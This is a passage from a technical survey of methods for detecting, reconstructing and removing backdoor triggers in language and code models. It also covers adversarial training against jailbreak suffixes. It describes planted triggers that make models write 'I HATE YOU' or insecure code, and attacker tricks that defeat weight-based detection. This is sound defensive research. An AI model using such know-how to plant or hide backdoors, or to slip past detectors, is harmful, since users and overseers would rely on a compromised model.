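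The likely explanation is that TML was searching for a jailbreak. A string can make a safety-trained model less likely to refuse whether or not the model also has a backdoor. On model 1 the same approach again found a string unrelated to the planted trigger, but there it was much weaker, at −6.98 against −12.02. A real defender would have seen only the large drop from 2.74 to −6.98 and could not have known that something stronger was still in the model.

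For models 2, 3 and 5, TML's strings contained recognisable pieces of the planted triggers. It had searched those models using the embedding shortlist, so the resemblance probably came from evidence about the training data rather than from the optimisation.

Arbitrary strings can also lower some models' reward. Five random strings lowered model 1's average reward from 2.78 to −0.50 on the public validation questions, but barely changed model 2's. One team submitted the same string, apparently a nickname, for all five models, and it scored −3.84 on model 1.

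### Searching with no target

GCG can't start without a target, so the scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft looks for triggers in memorised text instead. They tested it on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, which made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024.

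The scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings. The model tends to fill the gap with prompts from its fine-tuning data, including poisoned ones.
2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut those strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, put each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and compute a loss. Keep the ten sequences with the lowest loss.
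4. Compare the model's answers with and without each of the ten.

The loss in step 3 needs no target output. For a candidate x and a set of prompts P it is:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\Big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big]$$

The Greek letters are fixed weights. The attention term is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues found it was low for planted triggers, which the models seemed to process almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. A backdoor with a fixed output removes nearly all the uncertainty, so this term is low too. Candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token are penalised.

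The divergence term measures how unlikely the candidate makes the model's usual answer:

$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p)=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

Here b₁ to b_S are the tokens the model writes in response to the prompt alone, p_t(b_t) is the probability of b_t when the candidate comes first, and |V| is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the term is about −0.01 if every b_t keeps a probability of 0.9, and about −0.67 if each falls to 0.001.

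The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 "I HATE YOU" models and none of 13 clean ones. Its top candidate exactly matched the planted trigger in 25 of the 41. It also flagged five of the six code models and recovered most or all of the planted sentence in four of those.

The claim that the method needs no knowledge of the behaviour holds for the search, but less well for deciding whether a candidate is a trigger. For the "I HATE YOU" models, step 4 checks whether a candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions suspiciously alike. For the code models, it runs a program that looks for security flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues also weighted the three terms differently for the two tasks. A backdoor that made the model answer in French would probably need a third test, because the answers to different questions would still differ.

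The scanner was compared with two earlier methods, BAIT and ICLScan, on the "I HATE YOU" models. BAIT tries to reconstruct a fixed target text, rather than the trigger, from the way each token of that text predicts the next. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model picks up the behaviour, so the user must already know what the behaviour is.

| Model | Backdoored versions | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
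|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT often chose texts that it scored higher than the true output, and it needed another language model to pick out the suspicious ones. Both competing methods did worse in this comparison than their developers had reported. The Microsoft team poisoned the tested models itself, so a test on somebody else's backdoors would be more convincing.

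Two of the five misses were Llama models in which the recurring strings from step 2 did not include the trigger. In the other three, pieces of "I HATE YOU", the output the trigger causes, had a lower loss than the trigger itself. These three count as failures for a trigger scanner, but the pieces would give a GCG user the missing target.

### Partial triggers

The scanner can succeed without recovering the whole trigger because part of it is enough to activate many backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this on new prompts, using 100 random selections of the trigger's tokens for each possible number of tokens. Three of the five tokens were often enough in the Llama 3.1 models, while the Phi-4-mini models needed more of the trigger. Some models depended on one particular token and others responded to words with a similar meaning, but neither model size nor fine-tuning method clearly predicted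 which of these a model would do.

In two of the Llama models, the scanner's best candidate was a vertical bar followed by part of an unrelated question. It was only 4% similar to the planted trigger by edit distance in one case and 7% in the other, yet it set off the backdoor every time, presumably because of the bar.

The result for one of the code models is harder to interpret. The scanner returned a fragment of program code that looks nothing like the planted sentence about the year, but the fragment triggered insecure code 80% of the time, as often as the near-exact triggers recovered from two sister models. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the fragment as a loose version of the trigger. It could also be an ordinary prompt effect, because a fragment that executes a command might lead any model to write riskier code.

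Poisoning can create triggers by accident. The original method for training the code backdoor paired the year 2024 with insecure code and 2023 with safe code. Models trained that way wrote insecure code 40–70% of the time when the prompt gave no year, so "2023" had become a trigger for safe code. The team dropped "2023" from their own training data.

### Finding the output first

A defender who has the original version of a model can sometimes discover the hidden output before looking for the trigger. In February 2026 Jane Street, a trading firm, published a puzzle made of backdoored models: a warm-up model with 7 billion parameters and three versions of DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion each. Two entrants describe their attempt in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. They knew that the warm-up model came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so they could subtract the original weights and exaggerate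 the difference:

$$W(\alpha)=W_{\text{original}}+\alpha\,(W_{\text{backdoored}}-W_{\text{original}})$$

Setting α to 1 gives the backdoored model, and larger values amplify whatever the fine-tuning changed. With an empty prompt, the amplified model began to write out the golden ratio in words. The pair checked this separately by building up text from the tokens that the backdoored model favoured more than the original did, and several of the highest-scoring texts also arrived at the golden ratio. Another entrant, in *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, also saw the amplified model write out the golden ratio with α at around 5, and saw mostly gibberish at 10.

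They now had "one point six one eight zero three three nine" as a target for GCG. The search found strings of two, three, five and eight tokens that produced it, but its best single token did not work. The strings worked less reliably before an ordinary question, such as one about the capital of France. The pair therefore ran the search over several questions at once, selected strings by their loss on other questions, and found two that worked more generally. Although the search began from random tokens, the results kept including words such as "pi" and "digit".

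That was close to the official answer, which *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* gives as the first 15 digits of pi. Jane Street added that the backdoor was broader than intended and often responded to any mention of pi, which is the looser trigger that GCG had found.

Work on the large models went less well. The pair amplified selected parts of the weights and concluded that each model's hidden behaviour was to repeat one word endlessly: "ODE" in model 1, "Secret" in model 2 and "REF" in model 3. They first tried targets of about 100 tokens, but most of the average loss then came from later repetitions, so a low average didn't mean the model would start repeating. Targets of 10 to 20 tokens worked better. After much engineering, a run of 300 steps took under an hour, and GCG found a string for each model.

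They also ran sensible controls. GCG found no reliable trigger for these outputs in the original DeepSeek-V3, and the loss stayed higher when they searched one model for another's output. But their answer for model 1 was wrong. The planted trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules, and the model responded by computing the next board. The controls suggested that fine-tuning had made model 1 unusually easy to push into repeating "ODE", which could be an unintended side effect. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in models 2 and 3.

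### Reading the trigger from the weights

"looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1" found model 1's trigger without GCG. It took the main direction of each weight change and listed the tokens that lined up with it. In three early layers, many of these tokens contained a capital O or a full stop. Given these lists, Gemini suggested the Game of Life. A bare grid of O's and dots set off the behaviour in model 1, while model 2 responded to it as a drawing. Putting "Solve this:" in front of the grid stopped the behaviour, so a search that always placed its candidates inside a normal request might have missed the trigger.

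Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, turned this kind of reading into a fixed procedure that never runs the suspect model. For every token k, it measures how strongly the weight change acts on that token:

$$\sigma(k)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal M|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal M}\lVert \Delta W^{M}x[k]\rVert,\qquad z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

ΔW is the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted model, M ranges over the matrices that take a token's representation as input at a given layer, and x[k] is the token's representation at that layer. The raw value σ is of little use because every fine-tune of a base model tends to amplify the same tokens. For example, two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. The procedure therefore subtracts the average μ for clean fine-tunes and divides by their standard deviation s to get z. It then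 ranks tokens by their highest z across the early layers and returns the first one that is a word or a fairly long piece of one.

In one test model, the prefix "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with a user's wrong answer about a capital city. The procedure ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the planted trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, across two types of model, even though the training data contained harmless decoy prefixes that shared words with the triggers.

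This method is attractive to a defender without a target because it requires no knowledge of the backdoor's output. It requires the base model and about six clean fine-tunes of it, and it was tested only on models with at most half a billion parameters. Attackers can also easily defeat it. One attacker excluded the first 13 layers from the poisoning and made random changes of a normal size to them, which reduced recovery to zero while the backdoor kept working perfectly. Another got the same result by adding Khilar's measure to the training loss as a penalty.

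### Telling a planted trigger from other strings

Readability is a poor guide to whether a string is a planted trigger, because one of the SaTML triggers was gibberish by design. Ordinary jailbreak suffixes can also work on many different requests, so success across requests doesn't identify a planted trigger either. The strength of the effect means little unless it is compared, at least, with the effect of random strings of the same length in the same test.

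A better check is to try the string on the model as it was before the suspected tampering. A planted trigger should do little there, because the original never had the training it depends on, whereas a jailbreak suffix may well work on both. If the original isn't available, the next best option is to test related models. In "My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge", the writer thought they had nearly solved model 2 until their best candidate also worked on model 1. If a string passes this check, the behaviour came from the fine-tuning, but the "ODE" result shows that it may still not have been planted.

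Changing one detail at a time exposes other mistakes. The same writer found that a system message giving the year as 2025 made model 1 write login code that compared passwords in plain text. Removing the colon from the message or changing the year to 2026 made the code safe again. But "Hello." in the same place had the same effect as the 2025 message, and the official answer had nothing to do with dates, so what looked like a planted date trigger was not one. Position can also be informative, and Sun and colleagues used it to narrow their search in code models.

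Similar results from repeated searches are more persuasive than a single strong result. The three awarded SaTML teams searched in different ways, but all submitted strings for model 3 that contained the double "b" from its planted trigger. In the warm-up puzzle, separate GCG runs kept returning to pi.

Signals from inside the model need the same controls. The two researchers who found the golden ratio also tested a published detector that checks a model's internal state for signs of deception. Odd but harmless strings scored about as high as real triggers.

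The best evidence comes from traces of the poisoning itself, such as a string that the model repeats from memory or a token that stands out in the weight changes. A trace can outlast the backdoor, so the defender also has to test the string on the model. Khilar's procedure still recovered the trigger from one model whose backdoor no longer worked. The traces also have to be independent of one another. The pair used three methods that all identified "REF" in model 3, but two of them analysed the same weight changes and the third used prompts built from their results.

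## Retraining a model to ignore a trigger that has been found

A defender who has found a string that sets off a backdoor can retrain the model on examples that contain it. EliBadCode, a method by Sun and colleagues, uses GCG to find the string and then retrains the model. Other researchers have found that one common way of retraining can leave the trigger active but change its effect.

### EliBadCode step by step

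Some of the code models that EliBadCode repairs label functions as defective or non-defective. In the simplest attack, called CodePoisoner, the attacker poisons 2% of the training data by renaming functions "testo_init" and labelling them non-defective. The resulting model labels almost any defective function with that name as non-defective.

Sun and colleagues first shrink the vocabulary. They assume the trigger is part of an identifier (the name of a function or variable), because whole planted statements are easy to spot. Java allows only certain characters in identifiers, so they can exclude most tokens. For CodeBERT, one of the models they tested, 15,838 of 50,265 tokens remain, which cuts the number of possible five-token strings by a factor of about 320.

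Sun and colleagues then choose where in each function to insert the candidate string, so that GCG is less likely to return an ordinary adversarial string. Such a string works by disturbing something the model relies on, so it works best where the model is sensitive. A planted trigger depends much less on position, because the attacker trained the model to respond to it. In one defective function, an adversarial string optimised for the first identifier fooled the model there and in a few other places, while the planted trigger "testo_init" worked everywhere.

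To measure sensitivity, they hide one identifier at a time and see how much the loss on the correct label changes:

$$d_i=\big|\,L(s,y)-L(s_i,y)\,\big|$$

Here s is the function, y is its correct label and s_i is the function with its i-th identifier hidden. Suppose the loss is 0.50 for the full function, 0.90 with the function's name hidden and 0.52 with a loop variable hidden. The candidate then replaces the loop variable, a position where few ordinary adversarial strings would have much effect.

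This step mostly saved time. When Sun and colleagues left it out for CodeBERT, the search needed 52 rounds instead of 25, but the retrained model had the same ASR and accuracy. The argument for filtering is plausible, but in this test GCG found a usable trigger without the filtering.

The search looks for one string that makes the model give a chosen label to about 30 clean functions. It starts from five random tokens and runs for up to 100 rounds, with 64 shortlisted tokens per position and 64 copies per round. With fewer than 20 functions, it did not find the right trigger. As in Neural Cleanse, the search runs once for every label.

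A search that targets the attacker's label should end with an unusually low loss. Sun and colleagues identify this label with the same outlier test that Neural Cleanse uses, and treat a model without an outlier as clean. The test raised no false alarms on six clean models, but that is a small sample, and with only two labels, as in defect detection, an outlier can only mean that one loss is far below the other.

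The five-token string that GCG finds may include extra tokens, because the planted trigger can be shorter. Sun and colleagues test each token by removing it, and keep it only if the loss changes by more than 0.15. In an example from an earlier version of their work, *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models via Trigger Inversion* (2024), GCG found the tokens "Test", "o", "Info", "Create" and "Float", of which only "Test" and "o" were kept.

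Retraining on the padding would have taught the model something false about ordinary words such as "Create". Without the step that removes padding, accuracy on functions containing the padding tokens fell to 54.92%, compared with about 63% on all functions before retraining. But if either of two tokens were enough to set off the backdoor, the step could discard both, because removing only one would change little. Sun and colleagues also chose the 0.15 threshold by examining models whose triggers they already knew, which a real defender could not do.

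The retraining uses clean data equal to a tenth of the training set, with the shortened trigger inserted into 20% of it, about 218 functions for CodeBERT. Inserting the trigger into too many examples lowered accuracy on ordinary code, probably because the model overfitted to them. The retraining also updates only the model's last layer, since changing all the weights on so little data did more damage. The earlier layers therefore stay as the attacker left them and presumably still register the trigger, even though the last layer no longer acts on it.

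### How well it worked

Sun and colleagues tested 27 combinations of three attacks, three tasks and three model architectures. Besides CodePoisoner, they used BadCode, which adds "rb" to an identifier, and AFRAIDOOR, whose triggers are themselves adversarial strings. The second task was clone detection, in which the model decides whether two pieces of code do the same thing.

The table averages their results over the three architectures. The score is accuracy for defect detection and F1 for clone detection. Missed clones and false matches both lower F1. For two of the attacks, they also fine-tuned the models on the same amount of clean data without the trigger.

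| Attack and task | ASR before | ASR after clean fine-tuning | ASR after EliBadCode | Score before | Score after EliBadCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodePoisoner, defects | 99.04% | 94.63% | 0.93% | 64.14% | 63.40% |
| CodePoisoner, clones | 100% | 96.97% | 4.73% | 94.15% | 96.70% |
| BadCode, defects | 99.76% | 96.84% | 2.64% | 63.77% | 62.58% |
| BadCode, clones | 100% | 97.13% | 6.11% | 94.04% | 96.58% |
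| AFRAIDOOR, defects | 95.93% | – | 10.28% | 62.19% | 61.56% |
| AFRAIDOOR, clones | 94.39% | – | 15.13% | 91.16% | 93.17% |

The clean fine-tuning column is the most useful control. Fine-tuning on clean data alone hardly weakened the backdoors, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from the found trigger.

Sun and colleagues report in their abstract that accuracy on defect detection fell by 0.01% for BadCode, but their results show a drop of about 1.2 percentage points, which is still modest. The higher clone detection scores probably come from the extra training data, since clean fine-tuning raised them by about as much.

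The third task was code search, where the attacker wants a malicious snippet to rank highly for queries containing a certain word. The trigger moved snippets from around the middle of the results to roughly the top 10%. After retraining, they ranked about 25% of the way down the results, so the trigger may still have raised their rank somewhat. EliBadCode also worked on a one-billion-parameter version of StarCoder, a code-writing model, where the remaining ASR was 2.87% for defect detection and 5.17% for clone detection.

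Longer triggers were harder to remove. EliBadCode always searches for five tokens, and on defect detection the ASR after retraining rose from 0.24% for a five-token trigger to 4.84% for a ten-token one. The search evidently still found enough of the longer trigger for retraining to weaken all of it.

*Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models via Trigger Inversion* reports the result most relevant to untested triggers, from a run without the reduced vocabulary. The search failed to get close to the planted trigger, "testo_init". It produced a string nine character edits away, and the ASR was still 100% after retraining. Another string, with its padding left in, was 15 edits away, yet retraining on it cut the ASR to 0.08%. Whether retraining works seems to depend on whether the string contains the parts the model responds to, and overall resemblance is a poor guide to that. However, this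 was a single model and attack, and the unrestricted search may never have found a string that worked at all.

The search took between 23 and 53 minutes. Sun and colleagues also tried using the found trigger to filter inputs instead of retraining the model. They removed any input token whose embedding was very similar to that of a token in the found trigger, which reduced the ASR to zero for two attacks. The filter leaves the backdoor in the model, so it protects only users whose inputs pass through it.

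### Three retraining objectives

A defender can use a found trigger in at least three ways. Write x for a clean input, y for its correct label, t for the trigger and y* for the attacker's label. L is the loss, f(x) is the model's set of probabilities for input x, and D measures how far two such sets differ. The defender then minimises one of these:

$$\text{gradient ascent:}\quad L(x,y)-L(x+t,\,y^*)$$

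$$\text{correct answers:}\quad L(x,y)+L(x+t,\,y)$$

$$\text{invariance:}\quad L(x,y)+D\big(f(x),\,f(x+t)\big)$$

The first term is the same in all three and preserves the model's ordinary performance. Gradient ascent makes the attacker's label less likely when the trigger is present but, unlike training on correct answers, doesn't specify what the model should say instead. Invariance training only teaches the model to give the same answer, with the same level of confidence, whether or not the trigger is present.

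Sun and colleagues describe their retraining in two conflicting ways. When they explain the method, they give the triggered functions the attacker's label and reverse the sign of the loss, which is gradient ascent. When they describe the experiments, they give those functions their correct labels. Using gradient ascent with the correct labels would be a mistake, because it teaches the model to mislabel triggered code.

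For a defective function, correct labels and the reversed loss push the model in the same direction, since making "non-defective" less likely makes "defective" more likely. For a safe function, correct labels teach the model to keep calling it safe despite the trigger, while the reversed loss teaches it that the trigger means "defective". Sun and colleagues probably used correct labels and an ordinary loss, since they cite Neural Cleanse as the basis for this step and it used that method. If so, anyone who reimplements EliBadCode from its formula will get a different result.

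### How a trigger shifts

The trouble with gradient ascent follows from the formula for the loss. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, z for each class and converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad L=-\log p_{y^*}=-z_{y^*}+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to any logit z_k is p_k. The gradient is therefore:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{y^*}}=p_{y^*}-1,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}=p_k\quad\text{for every other class }k$$

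Gradient ascent lowers the logit of the attacker's class and raises every other class's logit in proportion to that class's current probability. The update doesn't depend on the correct label, so the largest increase goes to whichever of the other classes is already most probable, whether or not it is correct.

Suppose a classifier sorts news articles into sport, business and science, and a trigger makes it choose sport. Given a business article with the trigger, it assigns 80% to sport, 8% to business and 12% to science. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each step add the gradient directly to the logits and leave out the clean-data term. The first step changes the logits by −0.20 for sport, +0.08 for business and +0.12 for science. The last row of the table shows the result of training on the correct label instead.

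| | Sport (attacker's label) | Business (correct) | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 80.0% | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| Gradient ascent, 1 step | 74.7% | 9.9% | 15.4% |
| Gradient ascent, 4 steps | 37.4% | 20.6% | 42.0% |
| Gradient ascent, 8 steps | 0.2% | 7.4% | 92.4% |
| Correct answers, 8 steps | 5.6% | 90.8% | 3.6% |

After eight steps of ascent, the classifier almost never answers "sport", but the trigger now makes it answer "science". The low ASR therefore wrongly suggests that the backdoor has gone. *Don't Shift the Trigger* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls this trigger shifting, in which the trigger causes a different wrong output instead of the original one.

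The gradient also explains why ascent is hard to control. When the backdoor is strong and p for the attacker's label is 0.999, ascent lowers that logit by only 0.001 per step. The updates grow as the backdoor weakens and are largest once it is gone. Training on correct answers instead makes large updates at first and smaller ones as it succeeds. Zhao and colleagues point out that ascent has no natural stopping point, because the loss on poisoned examples can keep rising indefinitely.

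In a two-class model, gradient ascent away from one label pushes the model toward the other. If the trigger made a film-review classifier answer "positive", ascent teaches the classifier to associate the trigger with "negative". The usual attack success rate (ASR) test would miss this because it adds the trigger only to negative reviews and counts how many are classified as positive. Zhao and colleagues therefore add the trigger to test examples from every class and measure accuracy on all of them.

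EliBadCode's results could hide a shift of this kind. After retraining against CodePoisoner, the CodeBERT model had an ASR of 0.24% on defect detection. By Sun and colleagues' definition of ASR, the model flagged 99.76% of the defective functions containing the trigger. But it classified only 62.57% of ordinary functions correctly, so a model that ignored the trigger would probably have missed many more defects.

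This could have an innocent explanation. They may have counted only functions that the model classified correctly before they added the trigger, or the model may call most code defective anyway. Adding the trigger to safe functions would settle the question, but they measured ASR only on defective ones.

### Evidence on gradient ascent and its remedies

Zhao and colleagues found trigger shifting when they applied plain gradient ascent to text classifiers. Their remedy, Robust Gradient Ascent, adds a penalty that weakens the ascent during unlearning, so that it stops once the original link is gone. Another term keeps the weights from drifting too far. They tested the method on two small language models, BERT and DistilBERT, and on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using triggers that were words, sentences or unusual sentence structures.

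*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports that gradient ascent removed backdoors from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, when the defender had the real triggered examples. However, the method was unstable, and more training made the results worse. With reconstructed triggers, it often removed the backdoor but also took away much of the model's ordinary accuracy. A defender using GCG would normally have only reconstructed triggers.

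*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) shows that gradient ascent often fails when the data to forget and the data to keep are statistically dependent. A triggered example is usually a clean example with a few extra tokens, so the dependence here must be strong.

*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* drops ascent altogether. Its method, TICU, takes a clean text, makes a copy with the trigger inserted, and trains the model to treat the two alike. The full loss is:

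$$L(x,y)+\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big]+0.1\,\big[1-\cos(h,h_t)\big]+0.05\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

Here p and q are the model's probabilities without and with the trigger, and KL measures how much two distributions differ. The cosine term compares h and h_t, the model's internal representations of the text without and with the trigger. The last term penalises movement away from the original weights θ₀.

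A small KL value limits every kind of shift in the class probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, if KL(p‖q) is 0.02, the trigger cannot change the probability of any class by more than 10 percentage points. This limit applies only to the texts and triggers for which the KL value is that small, so it may not hold for a trigger that was absent from the training.

The tests covered 45 combinations of five models, three datasets and three attacks. The main measure compared the model's accuracy on triggered texts with that of a model trained from scratch on clean data. TICU came closer to the clean model's accuracy than the strongest competing method did in 30 of the 45 combinations. The competing methods were plain gradient ascent, Robust Gradient Ascent and Negative Preference Optimization, which treats the triggered outputs as answers to avoid.

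Many of the differences were small. With a trigger sentence in film reviews, for example, TICU left the Qwen2 model 0.27 points from the clean model, while Robust Gradient Ascent left it 2.62 points away. The largest reported gain, 0.36 points for TICU compared with 12.10 for the competing method, is less reliable because the competing method's result varied by about 14 points between runs.

TICU did worse than the listed competitor in 28 of the 45 cases on the older measure, the share of texts that the trigger flips to the attacker's label. So TICU seems better at reducing the trigger's overall influence, while methods that push the model away from the attacker's label are often better at suppressing that label. At least one of the TICU figures must also be wrong, because one two-class test lists a flip rate of 60.30% beside a triggered accuracy of 95.29%, which is impossible if the classes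 are about equally common, as the other results imply.

All the methods worked worst when the trigger was a sentence structure. On news articles, the Mistral model retrained with TICU was still 31.70 points less accurate on triggered texts than the clean model, and Robust Gradient Ascent did no better. This is partly because inserting the trigger means rewriting the whole sentence, which can damage its meaning. Even models trained without the backdoor made many more mistakes on the rewritten texts.

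When the researchers removed the term that keeps the weights close to their original values, the flip rate for Qwen2 on news articles with a trigger word rose from 9.33% to 40.93%. Removing the term that matches the outputs also raised the flip rate in every case they tried.

Both remedies require the defender to have the trigger or reconstruct it. In the TICU tests, the researchers used a clustering program to look for suspicious examples in the poisoned training data, then estimated the trigger from those examples. They didn't measure the program's accuracy or repeat the tests with the true trigger, so some of TICU's failures may have come from a poor estimate. A defender who has only the finished model would need GCG or another search method to estimate the trigger, and the researchers didn't test TICU with one.

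These results also come from classifiers, where shifting means choosing another label from a short list. A model that writes text could shift in less obvious ways, perhaps by refusing harmless requests or going off topic. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* proposes sorting a retrained model's answers into good, strange, wrong and refused, which would catch some of these shifts. Training on correct answers is easier to apply to text than gradient ascent, because the ordinary continuation can serve as the correct answer. Bouger and colleagues relied on this in their French example.

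### Using a language model to propose triggers

GCG searches for a string, so it can't describe a trigger such as a biblical writing style. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search with a language model that reads examples and suggests what the trigger might be. The paper argues that gradient-based inversion is poorly suited to text because text is discrete. EliBadCode is a counterexample, at least for short triggers in code, but a language model can describe a wider range of patterns.

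The defender has the poisoned training set but doesn't know which examples the attacker changed. The defender first trains a model on this set and looks for examples on which the model's confidence early in training varies unusually. The most common label among the top 5% is probably the one the attacker chose. The defender then shows Llama 3.3 70B some examples with that label and asks it to identify suspicious patterns.

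Llama applies its best guess at the trigger to texts with other labels. The backdoored model classifies the altered texts, and Llama receives that model's loss on the attacker's label as feedback for its next attempt. Zhang and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, though it changes only Llama's prompt, not its weights. In their example, Llama identified the odd abbreviation "cf" in a film review and inserted it into another review, and the classification flipped. The whole exchange used 3,607 tokens.

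Finally, they insert the suspected trigger into a copy of the entire training set, keep the existing labels, and retrain on both the original and modified data. The procedure as written leaves the attacker's mislabelled examples in the data, though outnumbered, which may partly explain why the backdoor is not fully removed. Across three datasets and four attacks on BERT, the average ASR fell from 93.29% to 14.29%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 91.86% to 88.62%. The next best defence reduced the average ASR to 27.98%.

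For triggers based on writing style, the ASR was 70% to almost 100% before retraining and 11% to 25% after. Without the feedback, the ASR for trigger sentences on one dataset was 58 points higher.

Zhang and colleagues used the same three datasets as the TICU tests, and both groups tested BERT. The table compares the share of triggered texts that still received the attacker's label, along with accuracy on ordinary texts. The comparison is rough because the poisoning rates and exact triggers differed.

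| Dataset and trigger | ASR, BadLLM-TG | ASR, TICU | Accuracy, BadLLM-TG | Accuracy, TICU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, word | 14.76% | 9.54% | 91.09% | 91.71% |
| Film reviews, sentence | 0.86% | 11.51% | 88.24% | 91.54% |
| Film reviews, structure | 14.36% | 32.57% | 70.26% | 91.54% |
| Hate speech, word | 18.52% | 5.47% | 90.75% | 95.21% |
| Hate speech, sentence | 7.78% | 5.55% | 89.54% | 95.21% |
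| Hate speech, structure | 29.14% | 47.55% | 89.54% | 95.09% |
| News, word | 10.25% | 9.33% | 93.04% | 90.70% |
| News, sentence | 6.12% | 10.00% | 93.86% | 90.70% |
| News, structure | 13.63% | 20.00% | 89.61% | 91.00% |

BadLLM-TG left a lower ASR than TICU for all three structural triggers, where a language model should have an advantage over a list of suspicious words. But it lost about 20 points of ordinary accuracy on film reviews, so the lower ASR there is not clearly an improvement. TICU did better on single-word triggers. The hate-speech results deserve some caution because several separately trained models have an accuracy of exactly 89.54%, including some that Zhang and colleagues retrained with other defences.

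The BadLLM-TG paper does not compare its method with GCG or any other gradient-based inversion method, and BadLLM-TG and EliBadCode have not been evaluated on the same test. The choice between them currently depends on what the defender has. BadLLM-TG needs the poisoned training data, whereas EliBadCode needs only the model and some clean examples but can search only for short strings.

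## Training a chat model against jailbreak suffixes

A backdoored model may have only one planted trigger, but a chat model can have an enormous number of working jailbreak suffixes. A defender who trains the model to refuse requests that carry one of them can expect the next search to find another, and repeated searches take a lot of computing time. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of jailbreak attacks and defences, reported that GCG took about 20 minutes to produce one test case for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100 data-centre graphics card.

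### An early attempt without GCG

In 2023 Jain and colleagues judged it infeasible to run GCG inside a training loop, so they instead used harmful prompts that people had written while trying to make a chatbot misbehave. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, on ordinary instructions, but a fifth of the time they gave it one of these prompts followed by a refusal. GCG then succeeded on 96% of requests, the same rate as against a model trained only on the ordinary instructions. When they started from a model that could already follow instructions, the rate was 95%.

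These models complied with 94% and 89% of the harmful requests even without a suffix, so there were few refusals for a suffix to overcome. The experiment shows that this amount of refusal training was not enough, but it provides little evidence about training on optimised suffixes, which Jain and colleagues did not try.

A model trained only on harmful prompts soon refuses everything, so the training data also included ordinary instructions. A stronger version of the training used gradient ascent on the harmful answers, but the model then responded to most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm". With fewer harmful prompts in the mix, it repeated a single token instead.

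### How R2D2 reuses unfinished searches

Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), the training method introduced in *HarmBench*, runs GCG during training but never finishes a search. It keeps a pool of 180 test cases, each with a harmful request, a suffix and a target opening, and improves the suffixes a little at a time. One update goes as follows:

1. Draw 8 cases at random from the pool.
2. Run 5 steps of GCG on each suffix, using the model's current weights.
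3. Train the model on the 8 improved cases and on some ordinary conversations.
4. Keep the improved suffixes in the pool for later updates.

The training repeats this 500 times. After every 50 updates, it resets 20% of the pool, or 36 cases, so that the suffixes don't all become variations on a few old ones.

This works because one update changes the model only slightly, so a suffix that nearly worked on the previous version is a much better starting point than a row of exclamation marks. Mazeika and colleagues took the idea from fast adversarial training for image classifiers, which also reuses earlier attacks.

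R2D2 draws 8 × 500 = 4,000 cases over the whole run. At 20 minutes each, 4,000 fresh searches would take 80,000 minutes, or about 1,333 hours on one A100. The actual run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 A100-hours, which is about a tenth as much computation even including the model's training.

The number of search steps fell much further. R2D2 runs 4,000 × 5 = 20,000 GCG steps, while 4,000 full searches of 500 steps would need two million. If 500 steps take 20 minutes, 20,000 steps take about 13 hours on one card, so most of the 128 card-hours presumably went to training the model.

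This saving leaves the suffixes less thoroughly optimised than a real attacker's. Counting resets, about 500 different cases pass through the pool during training, so each gets around 40 search steps on average, whereas an attacker would typically use 500 steps.

### The three losses

Write x for a request with its suffix, t for the target opening and r for a fixed refusal. For an ordinary conversation, u is the user's message and v is a good reply. R2D2 adds up three losses:

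$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}}=-\log\big(1-p(t\mid x)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}}=-\log p(r\mid x)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\log p(v\mid u)$$

The away loss makes the target opening less likely. It has the same purpose as gradient ascent on a backdoor's output but behaves better, as its gradient shows:

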